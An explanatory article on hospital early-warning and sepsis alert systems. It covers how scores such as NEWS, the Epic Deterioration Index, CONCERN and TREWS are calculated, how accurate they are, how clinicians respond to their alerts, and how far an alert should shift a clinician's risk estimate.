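# How clinicians weigh early-warning alerts against their own judgement

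## What an early-warning alert is and what it shows the clinician

An early-warning system is a score or model that uses recorded patient data to estimate how likely a hospital patient is to deteriorate or develop sepsis over a stated period. Deterioration here usually means a transfer to intensive care, a call to the rapid response team (the staff who come to a ward patient in sudden trouble), a cardiac arrest or death. Sepsis is a whole-body reaction to infection that causes organs to fail. When the estimated risk crosses a set threshold, the system sends staff an alert. Many hospitals now use embedded models, which run inside the electronic patient record and show their output next to the vital signs and test results that the nurse or doctor has usually read already.

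In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman had bowel surgery two days ago. Her heart rate is 112 beats a minute, her respiratory rate is 24 breaths a minute and her temperature is 37.9 °C. Her doctor has ordered a lactate test, a blood test that can indicate that tissues are short of oxygen, but the result is not back yet. An embedded model estimates her risk of intensive-care transfer or death within 24 hours at 22%. This is above the hospital's alert threshold of 15%, so the system sends an alert.

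### From recorded data to an alert

Older early-warning systems add up points. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) assigns a whole number of points to each of systolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature and level of consciousness, according to the range it falls in. A heart rate between 111 and 129 scores 2 points (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*), so the invented patient's heart rate of 112 scores 2. A total of 3 or 4 means intermediate risk, and anything above 4 means high risk. Nurses can calculate the total on paper, and if a measurement is missing, they often add up the rest.

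The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) works the same way with seven measurements, which *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* lists as the five in MEWS plus oxygen saturation and whether the patient is on supplemental oxygen. Its current version, NEWS2, is the standard across the NHS in England. It is based on expert opinion about which vital signs matter and leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that it produces many false positives.

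A statistical model replaces the experts' points with weights learned from past patients. In logistic regression, one of the simpler methods, developers mark which past patients later deteriorated, and a fitting procedure finds a weight for each input so that the weighted sum tends to be high for those patients and low for the others. For a new patient, the software multiplies each input by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum, z. It converts z into a risk between 0 and 1 using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the invented patient's model were of this kind, a z of −1.27 would give her a risk of 22%, and the 15% threshold would correspond to a z of −1.73.

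A regression can make finer distinctions than points do. Under MEWS, heart rates of 112 and 128 both score 2 points, but a regression can add a different amount for each. A model can also use far more of the record, including care-activity inputs, which record what staff did, such as ordering a lactate test, rather than the patient's physiology. If the invented patient's model uses such orders, her estimate may have risen when her doctor ordered the test, before anybody knew the result.

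Nobody can redo the model's calculation at the bedside, so many systems show an explanation, meaning whatever information the screen gives about why the model produced this estimate. The explanation is usually a ranked list of influential inputs, which are the recorded items that noticeably raised or lowered this patient's estimate. Some explanations also show each input's contribution, a number for how far it moved the estimate. Methods differ in how they calculate this number.

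A learned model may predict deterioration less accurately than a points score. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a comparison of six scores over 362,926 patient encounters at Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut. It used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not (0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect). The Epic Deterioration Index, a model that Epic supplies with its widely used patient record, scored 0.808, compared with 0.831 for the points-based NEWS and 0.895 for a machine-learning model called eCART. Epic responded that its index had outperformed both MEWS and NEWS in a Vanderbilt University study, at three and six hours before deterioration.

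An alert's accuracy also depends on the data the model uses. Using records of intensive-care patients, Wan and colleagues compared MEWS with a regression that used the MEWS measurements plus counts of how often staff had recorded observations. The regression's positive predictions were right 26% of the time, compared with 12% for MEWS, and it also identified slightly more of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

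### How accurate an alert is

Sensitivity is the probability that the system raises an alert for a patient who goes on to have the event. Specificity is the probability that it raises no alert for a patient who does not have the event. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are followed by the predicted event. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 22 of every 100 patients with an estimate of 22% go on to have the event.

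The hospital chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more patients who deteriorate but also produces more false alerts. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, measured this trade-off for the Epic index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest in 2021. Staff never saw the scores, so they could not act on them. For every score, the researchers checked whether the patient went on a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died within 12 hours.

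| Score threshold (0–100) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Scores to review per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50.2% | 84.5% | 2.1% | 48 |
| 63.9 | 10.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% | 12 |
| 68.3 | 7.9% | 99.5% | 10.0% | 10 |

The positive predictive values are low mostly because deterioration is rare. About 0.7% of the scores preceded one, so out of 100,000 scores, roughly 700 come before a deterioration and 99,300 do not. A threshold of 37.4 flags about 350 of the 700, but it also flags 15.5% of the 99,300, or around 15,400 false positives. About 2 in every 100 flagged scores are therefore true positives. Epic's software produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for six hours produces about two dozen flagged scores. A ward that sends one alert per patient would get far fewer alerts than a reader might infer from the table. Byrd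 and colleagues also found that the index was poorly calibrated, with risk estimates that were consistently too high.

Stanford's hospital chose a threshold of 65, where sensitivity and positive predictive value were both 20%. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) reports that most clinicians in the project team's focus group wanted to be alerted to a patient with a one-in-five chance of a rapid response call or a move to intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours. They accepted that the model would miss four out of five of the patients who deteriorated. Stanford's positive predictive value is more than double what Byrd and colleagues found at nearly the same score. But Stanford counted rapid response calls as events, which the Midwestern records did not capture in usable form, and it used a different time window. A model's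 positive predictive value depends on the hospital and on how the event is defined, so it may not carry over to another hospital.

Hospitals also change thresholds just to reduce the number of alerts. In *Utilization of Deterioration Index Model to Improve Sepsis Management in Medical Unit*, Sherpa (2022) recorded 20%, 70% and 50% fewer Epic alerts on a 35-bed medical unit in the three months after the hospital raised its threshold from 50 to 60.

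### Three systems on the screen

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes alerts delivered as pop-up windows that the user must acknowledge before continuing, as scores on a list or dashboard that staff can check, and as messages to named members of staff. Pop-ups prompt action but interrupt work, and users tire of them when the alert threshold is too low. A score on a list doesn't interrupt anyone but is easier to miss.

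CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is a quiet alert. Its developers, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, based it on the observation that nurses who are worried about a patient check on her more often and write more about her, sometimes before her vital signs change (*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, 2021). The invented patient's CONCERN score would depend partly on how often her nurse had measured her heart rate, but not on the reading of 112 itself. The developers chose logistic regression partly because clinicians in focus groups wanted a model that someone could explain to them.

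A coloured circle beside each name in the patient list shows the clinician whether the patient's risk is low (green), increased (yellow) or high (red). The circle stays grey until the patient has 12 hours of records. Rossetti and colleagues set the colours so that 2–3% of patients would be red and 20–25% yellow, to limit alert fatigue. A red circle therefore shows that a patient ranks near the top of the ward for risk, but doesn't give that risk as a percentage.

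Clicking the circle opens a dashboard, which Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) describe in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*. It has five categories of input:

- the content of nursing notes
- how often nurses write notes
- how often they record vital signs
- how often they add comments to vital signs
- the giving of medication

The dashboard shows how much each category mattered for this patient, the entries behind it, a trend line, and where her score falls among all scores. The system has since been tested in a randomised trial. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the version in that trial produced a new score every hour.

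The Epic Deterioration Index draws mainly on physiology. It uses a form of logistic regression to score a patient's risk of a rapid response call, cardiac arrest, intensive-care transfer or death from 0 to 100. Houston Methodist's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021) lists 16 inputs, including age, recent vital signs and laboratory results, supplemental oxygen and neurological assessments; Stanford counts 31. Doctors at Houston Methodist can add the score as a column in the patient list, and the overview report in the patient's chart shows the score with its contributing factors. Stanford's staff can see each measure's relative contribution to the score.

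The score is easy to misread as a percentage. At Stanford, a score of 65 corresponded to a risk of about one in five. The team there eventually stopped showing the prediction alone and explained the score in the alert. The alert includes the patient's name, a statement that her risk is greater than 20% over the next 6 to 18 hours, and an instruction for the nurse to contact the charge nurse and the primary team.

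TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, covers only sepsis. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Bayesian Health sells it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the version in use at a 285-bed community hospital when its staff were interviewed in 2018 and 2019. Its page in the patient record had sections for the nurse's assessment, the doctor's evaluation and the management of treatment. After an alert, the doctor could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. The page listed the measurements in the model with their values and starred the most important ones without ranking them. At the clinicians' request, this version did not alert until the record showed some sign of organ dysfunction.

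The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the sepsis-flagging part of TREWS on 30 April 2026, and Bayesian Health (2026) announced the clearance on 12 May. It was a 510(k) clearance, which means that the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market (CIDRAP, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). The cleared software uses 115 inputs, including medications, procedures and consult orders. It displays "Sepsis Risk High" with a summary of clinical factors that may have contributed.

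The summary that the FDA (2026) published with its decision is less favourable to the device than the news coverage was. In 7,732 hospital encounters, the device raised an alert within 24 hours of onset in 79.4% of those with sepsis (sensitivity) and raised none in 89.5% of those without (specificity). The company had set a target for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures. For sensitivity it was 74.2%, but the FDA accepted the device on its overall performance. About 3% of the encounters involved sepsis, and 11.7% of alerts were correct (the positive predictive value).

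Henry and colleagues report a much higher figure for the earlier version, with clinicians confirming sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The two figures measure different things. The 38% comes from treating clinicians who had just seen the alert, and it excludes alerts that nobody evaluated. For the 11.7%, reviewers examined the records afterwards, and an alert counted as correct only if it fell within the 24 hours around the onset of sepsis. The earlier version also waited for organ dysfunction before alerting, which probably raised its figure. The lower figure is the safer guide for a nurse judging how often such an alert is right, at least where sepsis is about as rare as in the FDA's data.

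### Who receives the alert and who decides

Nurses and doctors on a unit can all see CONCERN's circles, and nursing directors have a dashboard for the whole unit. All TREWS users can see its page, but what they can do there depends on their role, so only those with authority to prescribe can place orders. At Stanford, the Epic alert goes to the phones of the nurse and junior doctors covering the patient. The nurse and the charge nurse assess the patient first, and the team then has two hours to hold a short discussion, in person or by phone. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) note in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* that the alert prompted the team to consider preventive steps but required no specific treatment.

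In each case the clinicians remain responsible for the decision. Under the FDA's terms for the TREWS device, staff must use it alongside clinical assessment and other laboratory data, and never as the sole basis for deciding that a patient has sepsis or is about to develop it. The doctors whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but if they disagreed with it they went with their own judgement. The invented patient's nurse and doctor also have to decide for themselves, with a 22% estimate on the screen, a lactate result still to come, and a patient they can examine.

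## What clinicians do when an alert arrives

When an alert appears, a nurse or doctor has to notice it, look again at the patient's recent vital signs and results, see the patient or ask someone who has, and then act, keep watching or dismiss the alert. Most of the evidence on this sequence comes from interviews in which clinicians describe what they usually do. Computer logs show more reliably whether anyone responded and how quickly, but they record only what staff clicked or typed, so they may not show the response of a nurse who reads an alert and goes straight to the bedside.

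### Noticing the alert

TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, alerts doctors with an icon in the patient list, and they can carry on working without clicking it. Most TREWS alerts still got a response, but other alerts that don't interrupt have done badly. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Enhancing in Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index* describes a pilot in which staff documented something after only 18 of 83 alerts, with a median delay of 11.7 hours. The true response rate was probably higher, because some nurses may have checked the patient and written nothing. But in a survey of 14 nurses, 79% said they would have preferred a pop-up, and all wanted the prediction somewhere else in the record.

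Some hospitals send alerts to staff whose job is to respond to them. HIT Consultant (2026) reports on 11 hospitals that sent Epic Deterioration Index alerts to the phones of their rapid response teams. Risk-adjusted deaths in hospital fell by 18% in a study of 23,132 patients. The programme combined the score, the phone messages and the response team, so we can't tell from this figure how much the messages contributed.

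At Duke University Hospital, the Sepsis Watch model estimates every hour each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Rapid response nurses monitor the results on a tablet, away from the emergency department, and phone the senior physician there about patients at high risk. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. Four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme, which may have made their accounts more favourable. The physicians said they were more likely to ignore an automatic alert than a colleague on the phone. They also complained that the calls came at random moments and often gave them no new information. Duke later stopped requiring a call when the physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

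### Checking the record and the patient

Clinicians seem to start from the patient's data and consider the early-warning score later, if at all. In a simulation published in 2024, 12 clinicians worked through sepsis-like cases in a mock patient record that included physicians' notes and a score. The clinicians didn't mention the score in their first case analyses, and began to discuss it in later cases, after the interviewers had asked about it. They weren't sure how to interpret it and based their decisions on the clinical data. The researchers described their attitude as "trust but verify". A score on a screen is easier to ignore than a phone call, so the result applies best to passive displays.

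Interviews about a score in real use show the same order. CARM, an English score, uses vital signs, blood tests, age and a few other items to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. In *Implementation and clinical utility of a Computer Aided Risk score for Mortality*, Dyson, McCrorie and colleagues interviewed eight doctors and one nurse in 2021, from the 123 staff with access to the score. Seven of the nine used it to check a judgement they had already made. One doctor said it had prompted a discussion with a patient's family about resuscitation, and that such decisions now came earlier. People who volunteer for an interview about a score are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so these nine may overstate how often staff looked at it.

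More recent interviews suggest that the score matters more before this stage, when staff decide whom to check. In *Be Really Careful about That*, Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025) showed prototype displays of deterioration scores to seven physicians and eight nurses, all with at least five years' experience. These clinicians found the scores particularly useful for choosing which patient to see first. One nurse pointed out that long-standing conditions can inflate a score, so staff still have to look back through the record to see what is going on.

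At Duke, the Sepsis Watch nurse reviews the patient's record before she phones the physician. She reads why the patient came in, the medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medications. One nurse said she looked mainly for the emergency staff's notes. Some nurses felt uncomfortable judging a patient on so little information and waited for more results before calling, which used up some of the time an early prediction should gain. The physician, who can examine the patient, then decides whether sepsis is likely. If so, the nurse makes sure the team orders and completes the standard tests and treatments.

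Nurses also go to the bedside in response to Duke's newer deterioration alerts, which went live at Duke Raleigh Hospital on 6 January 2026. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, a rounding nurse receives the notification, reviews the chart and makes a brief bedside assessment. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and talks to the senior doctor. For a less urgent concern, the nurse notifies the doctor on first call. The early figures were 190 notifications for 73 hospital stays, or between two and three per stay, so the nurse will often have assessed the patient after an earlier alert and can compare the two assessments.

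The TREWS users whom Henry and colleagues interviewed in 2018 and 2019 also relied on seeing the patient. An emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The users described it as a second pair of eyes, useful for catching a change while they were busy with someone else.

### Forming and testing an explanation for the alert

When a deterioration alert arrives, clinicians still have to work out the cause. The invented patient's fast pulse and breathing could be due to pain, a chest infection, a blood clot in the lung or a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel. Her doctor has to think of these possibilities and then look for findings that distinguish them, such as where it hurts, what her abdomen feels like and whether her lactate is high.

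For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia, between February 2022 and March 2023. They mapped the answers onto an existing model of clinical decision-making and placed alerts within it. In the model, a clinician takes in the current data and any changes, thinks of possible causes, gives interim care, assesses the patient to test those causes, and settles on the one that fits the pattern.

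An alert that arrives before the clinician has assessed the patient can start the search for a cause. A nurse manager described responding to a high score and a fast pulse by first considering the worst complications, such as a clot in the lung, and ruling them out. After an assessment, clinicians can use the score as further evidence for or against a suspicion. Participants found this later use very helpful in deciding what care to start and when.

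The clinicians interviewed were warier of alerts that name a disease. A nurse educator had seen colleagues fixate on sepsis when the patient had something quite different, but a junior doctor said that a warning of possible sepsis could prompt an undecided doctor to take blood cultures. Blythe and colleagues recommend that systems avoid suggesting a diagnosis until someone has examined the patient. That would guard against fixating on the wrong disease, but it would also remove the prompt that the junior doctor valued. We can't tell from 15 interviews which effect is larger.

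The Brisbane hospitals used Q-ADDS, a points-based score with set responses at each level, from more frequent observations up to an emergency team call. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts and about 116,000 admissions in 2019. Experienced nurses worried that their colleagues had learned to react to the score without asking what had caused it. One junior doctor complained about night-time calls for patients whose blood pressure was always near the alert limit and had dropped just below it.

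Several nurses had also seen staff fail to act on their own suspicions when there was no alert, because the score was still below the threshold. Users of more elaborate models worry about over-reliance too. One TREWS interviewee had seen clinicians let a tool direct them and stop assessing the patient.

### Acting, watching or dismissing

The largest set of figures on responses comes from TREWS. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) analysed the system's logs from five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. The system raised alerts in 31,591 patient encounters. For 89% of them, a doctor or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) voluntarily entered an evaluation, recording whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

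Both TREWS papers contrast the 89% with a response rate of 6–45% for most systems. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the lower range comes from decision-support tools for many clinical tasks and the 89% includes evaluations that clinicians entered long after the alert. Sepsis is urgent, so the three-hour figure of 73% is more informative, and it is still high for an alert that people can ignore. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University were entitled to revenue from the system, so a count by an outside team would be welcome.

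Responding to an alert is also different from agreeing with it, since most of the evaluations did not confirm sepsis. And clinicians can respond to nearly every alert even when the system adds little. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* covers 2,643 alerts on an obstetric unit in 2019 and 2020. Nurses acknowledged more than 99% of them. In 52% of cases, they responded that the doctor already knew and treatment was under way. In another 28%, they said they would notify the doctor, and these alerts are the most likely to have brought somebody new to the patient.

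In the TREWS logs, prompt evaluation of an alert depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Among 3,775 sepsis patients with no antibiotic order before the alert, emergency department clinicians were 1.22 times as likely as those on inpatient units to evaluate the alert within three hours. Recent experience with the alert had an effect of the same size. Prompt evaluation was also more likely on the day shift, and less likely when the unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Among patient factors, only age above 70 made a clear difference.

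The patient's condition mattered more once the clinician had opened the alert. Henry and colleagues looked at 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a prompt evaluation and then a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 (29%) of them. They were more likely to dismiss it if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in general, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Emergency clinicians and recent users of the system dismissed fewer of these alerts.

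Some of those dismissals may have been reasonable when the clinician made them. The researchers identified sepsis afterwards from the full record, whereas the clinician had to judge from what was known at the time. Patients whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed got an antibiotic order an adjusted median of 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts they dismissed or left unevaluated, but clinicians confirm the clearer cases and would probably have treated many of those sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted for several measures of illness, but they couldn't adjust for everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

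Closer monitoring is the hardest response to find in an alert log. Duke physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that they sometimes watched a patient more closely or ordered tests sooner even when they distrusted the prediction. If a doctor dismisses an alert but asks the nurse to repeat the patient's observations in half an hour, the log will show a dismissal even though the alert changed the patient's care.

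Newer accounts of sepsis alerts are less encouraging than the TREWS figures. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, clinicians rarely found that sepsis pop-ups were accurate or gave them new information. Many trainee doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, also published in 2026, found their hospitals' sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. These clinicians were judging different systems, so their complaints don't contradict the TREWS logs, but they suggest that a hospital installing a sepsis alert shouldn't expect clinicians to evaluate 89% of its alerts.

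### Nurses and doctors, juniors and seniors

Nurses often receive the alert and doctors often have to act on it, and the two groups want different information from it. In Brisbane, doctors wanted the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure. Nurses were more interested in what to do at each score, and a nurse consultant said that few clinicians, especially beginners, think in probabilities. The doctors also said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern about a patient than to the score.

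At Duke the nurses were more enthusiastic than the physicians. The nurses thought Sepsis Watch was accurate and much better than the tools they had used before, while the physicians talked about false alarms and septic patients it had missed. One physician could predict that the phone would ring an hour after ordering blood cultures. The physician had already thought of infection by then, so the alert partly reflected the physician's own earlier suspicion. The two groups also had different evidence. The project team gave the nurses data on the programme's success. Physicians mostly remember the model's mistakes unless they hear about cases that they missed and it caught, and several asked for that feedback.

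A score can also help a nurse persuade a doctor. *Beyond statistical prediction* (2013) is based on interviews with 27 nurses and 30 physicians at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, most of whom had recently cared for a patient whose score gave a false alarm or missed a deterioration. Nurses there calculated the score by hand on a paper form. They valued it despite these failures because a high number made it harder for a doctor to dismiss their worry. Less experienced nurses also used the form to look up normal vital signs for a child's age. But the nine surgeons interviewed barely knew that the score existed. If the invented patient's surgical team is like them, her nurse may have to explain what the 22% means before using it to persuade them.

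Junior staff in Brisbane still used scores this way a decade later, to back up requests for senior help. Clinicians there said scores were most useful at the start of a career, though they helped staff at any level decide whom to see first. The Duke physicians likewise thought Sepsis Watch would suit trainees better than themselves. These are all opinions, and senior doctors may be poor judges of how much help they need. The TREWS logs can't be used to test these opinions because they recorded recent experience with the alert, not years of practice.

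### Whether clinicians need the reasons at the bedside

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much clinicians need an explanation when an alert arrives. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were in training. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked generally well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

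The clinicians said they needed to know which inputs had most influenced the prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and then decide whether to order tests, return to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to be able to justify their decision to patients and colleagues. A junior intensive-care doctor said they would still give some weight to a number without an explanation, but less than to one they understood.

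Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not think that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision, and they had little time to explore the display of influential inputs. They trusted the system because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, colleagues had recommended it and studies had validated it.

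Three other sets of interviews bear on the dispute:

| Interviews | Tool | Explanation on the screen | Views on seeing the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | Imagined alerts | None | Needed the influential inputs, especially when they disagreed with the alert |
| Henry and colleagues | TREWS, in use | Measurements, with the most important starred | Understanding a single case would not change the decision |
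| Sandhu and colleagues | Sepsis Watch, in use | None | Some physicians wanted to know why the risk was high |
| Blythe and colleagues | Q-ADDS, in use | A points score | Wanted the size and direction of each input's effect |
| Butler and colleagues | Prototype displays | Scores, trends and contributing inputs | Divided on how much detail was useful |

The Brisbane clinicians worked with Q-ADDS every day and still asked for more transparency. Nurses there were frustrated that nobody at the hospital seemed to know how it produced its scores, even though it is a simple system that adds up points. The Toronto requests for transparency are weaker evidence, because clinicians there were discussing an imaginary tool and may have asked for more than they would use in a real one. The Toronto interview guide included a question about whether it would be helpful to see what had influenced the model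 most, which is hard to say no to. Most of the Toronto clinicians also knew something about machine-learning research.

The 2025 interviews don't fit this suspicion either. Butler and colleagues showed clinicians prototypes, so by this reasoning they should all have wanted more detail, but their views differed. One physician said they would probably dismiss a model without knowing what went into it. Another thought a rough indication of each input's contribution was enough. One comment on a comprehensive list was, "What am I going to do about the chloride at the bottom?"

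Time pressure explains more. The TREWS users didn't have time to explore, and the Toronto clinicians, who also worked in emergency and intensive care, rejected slow forms of explanation such as a comparison with similar past patients. But they thought seeing a few influential inputs would save time by directing them to the right part of the record. So a lack of time is a much stronger argument against a long explanation than against a short list of inputs.

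The two groups also agreed about trust more than their conclusions suggest. The Toronto clinicians said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients, and the TREWS users reported something similar. A clinician can rely on a system's track record when deciding whether to take its alerts seriously, and still want to know which inputs most influenced an alert when deciding how to respond to it.

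Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers meant by an explanation. Henry and colleagues asked about the calculations behind an alert, whereas the Toronto clinicians mainly wanted to know which of the patient's measurements had mattered. TREWS already marked those with stars. Its users were therefore saying that they could do without a deeper explanation when they already had a basic one, and nobody tested whether they would miss the stars. In the log study, the researchers suggested that showing each alert's context may have encouraged clinicians to use the system.

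I think the most important difference is how much the decision depended on the tool. In both Toronto scenarios the clinician saw no cause for alarm, so the model's prediction was the only reason to act. The TREWS alerts came only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which the clinician could check. This would also explain what happened at Duke, where physicians asked the nurses why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, and the nurses couldn't answer because the tool gave no reasons. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of staff views, similarly reports that some professionals valued predictions when the data were diffuse and it was hard to tell what to do next.

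None of these interview studies compared how the same clinicians responded to alerts they agreed with and alerts they doubted, so this account remains a guess. What clinicians ask for may also differ from what improves their decisions. If the account is right, a list of influential inputs is unlikely to affect whether the doctor examines the invented patient, because her pulse and breathing are reason enough. The doctor would have much more reason to open the list if the patient were sitting up comfortably with normal vital signs and the same 22% estimate.

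## How far an alert should change a clinician's estimate

Doctors can treat an alert like the result of a diagnostic test. A doctor who has a rough estimate of how likely sepsis is should raise it when an alert arrives, by an amount that depends on how much more often alerts occur in patients who develop sepsis than in patients who don't. The calculation is simple, but it gives the wrong answer when the alert and the doctor's estimate are based on the same facts, as they often are.

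### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 30% chance of sepsis means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. The prior odds are the clinician's odds before the alert. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which an alert, or its absence, multiplies those odds:

- ratio for an alert = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
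- ratio for no alert = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that hundreds of US hospitals had installed. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 stays they examined at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.33 / 0.17, or about 1.9, for an alert and 0.67 / 0.83, or about 0.8, for no alert.

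A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, or odds of 0.43, should multiply those odds by the alert's likelihood ratio of 1.9 when it fires. This gives odds of 0.82, or a probability of 45%. An initial estimate of 7% rises to about 13%, and one of 1% rises to about 2%. If no alert comes, the doctor who started at 30% should still be at about 26%. The Brisbane nurses worried about colleagues who held back when there was no alert, and with this model the lack of an alert was almost no reason to hold back.

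Whether a change in the estimate matters depends on what the doctor would do at each level of risk. Suppose a doctor would take blood cultures at 10% risk and start antibiotics at 40%. An alert that raises the estimate from 7% to 13% leads to cultures, and one that raises it from 30% to 45% leads to antibiotics, but a rise from 1% to 2% doesn't change what the doctor does. Blythe and colleagues likewise argue that early-warning scores are likely to be useful where the diagnosis or prognosis is uncertain.

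The ratio can also vary for the same model. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version at the same threshold in two county emergency departments. Counting only sepsis within six hours, they found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a specificity of 95.3%, which gives a ratio of about 3.1 for an alert.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Epic had reported better results for its model than the Michigan researchers found. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), a single model's positive predictive value was 11.4%, 6.8%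 or 5.9%, depending on which of three standard definitions the study used.

### The updated Epic model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts hospitals around Boston, using a threshold of 25 out of 100 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

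The table gives the likelihood ratios that follow from their results and shows how each would change a doctor's estimate if the doctor's reasons for it were independent of the alert.

| Model and site | Ratio for an alert | Prior of 1% becomes | Prior of 7% becomes | Prior of 30% becomes | Prior of 30%, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 1.9 | 2% | 13% | 45% | 26% |
| Updated, Michigan | 3.5 | 3% | 21% | 60% | 17% |
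| Updated, Oregon | 5 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 16% |
| Updated, Tufts | 5 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 16% |
| Updated, Emory (Atlanta) | 10 | 9% | 43% | 81% | 15% |
| Updated, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 15 | 13% | 53% | 87% | 15% |

The likelihood ratios for Emory and MetroHealth are rough, because a small rounding error in a specificity of 94% or 96% changes them a lot, but the differences between hospitals are still large. An alert should raise a doctor's estimate from 7% to about 21% in Michigan, but to about 53% at MetroHealth. The model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients had longer stays and more complicated illness. A doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume that an alert should change their estimate by the same amount at each one.

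Wong and colleagues (2026) ran the original version and the update on the same patients. At the same sensitivity, the positive predictive value was 7–14% for the original and 13–26% for the update. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the update in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, because the updated model's scores are unreliable then if there is no blood count yet. In Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the remaining cases in time, which is about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases.

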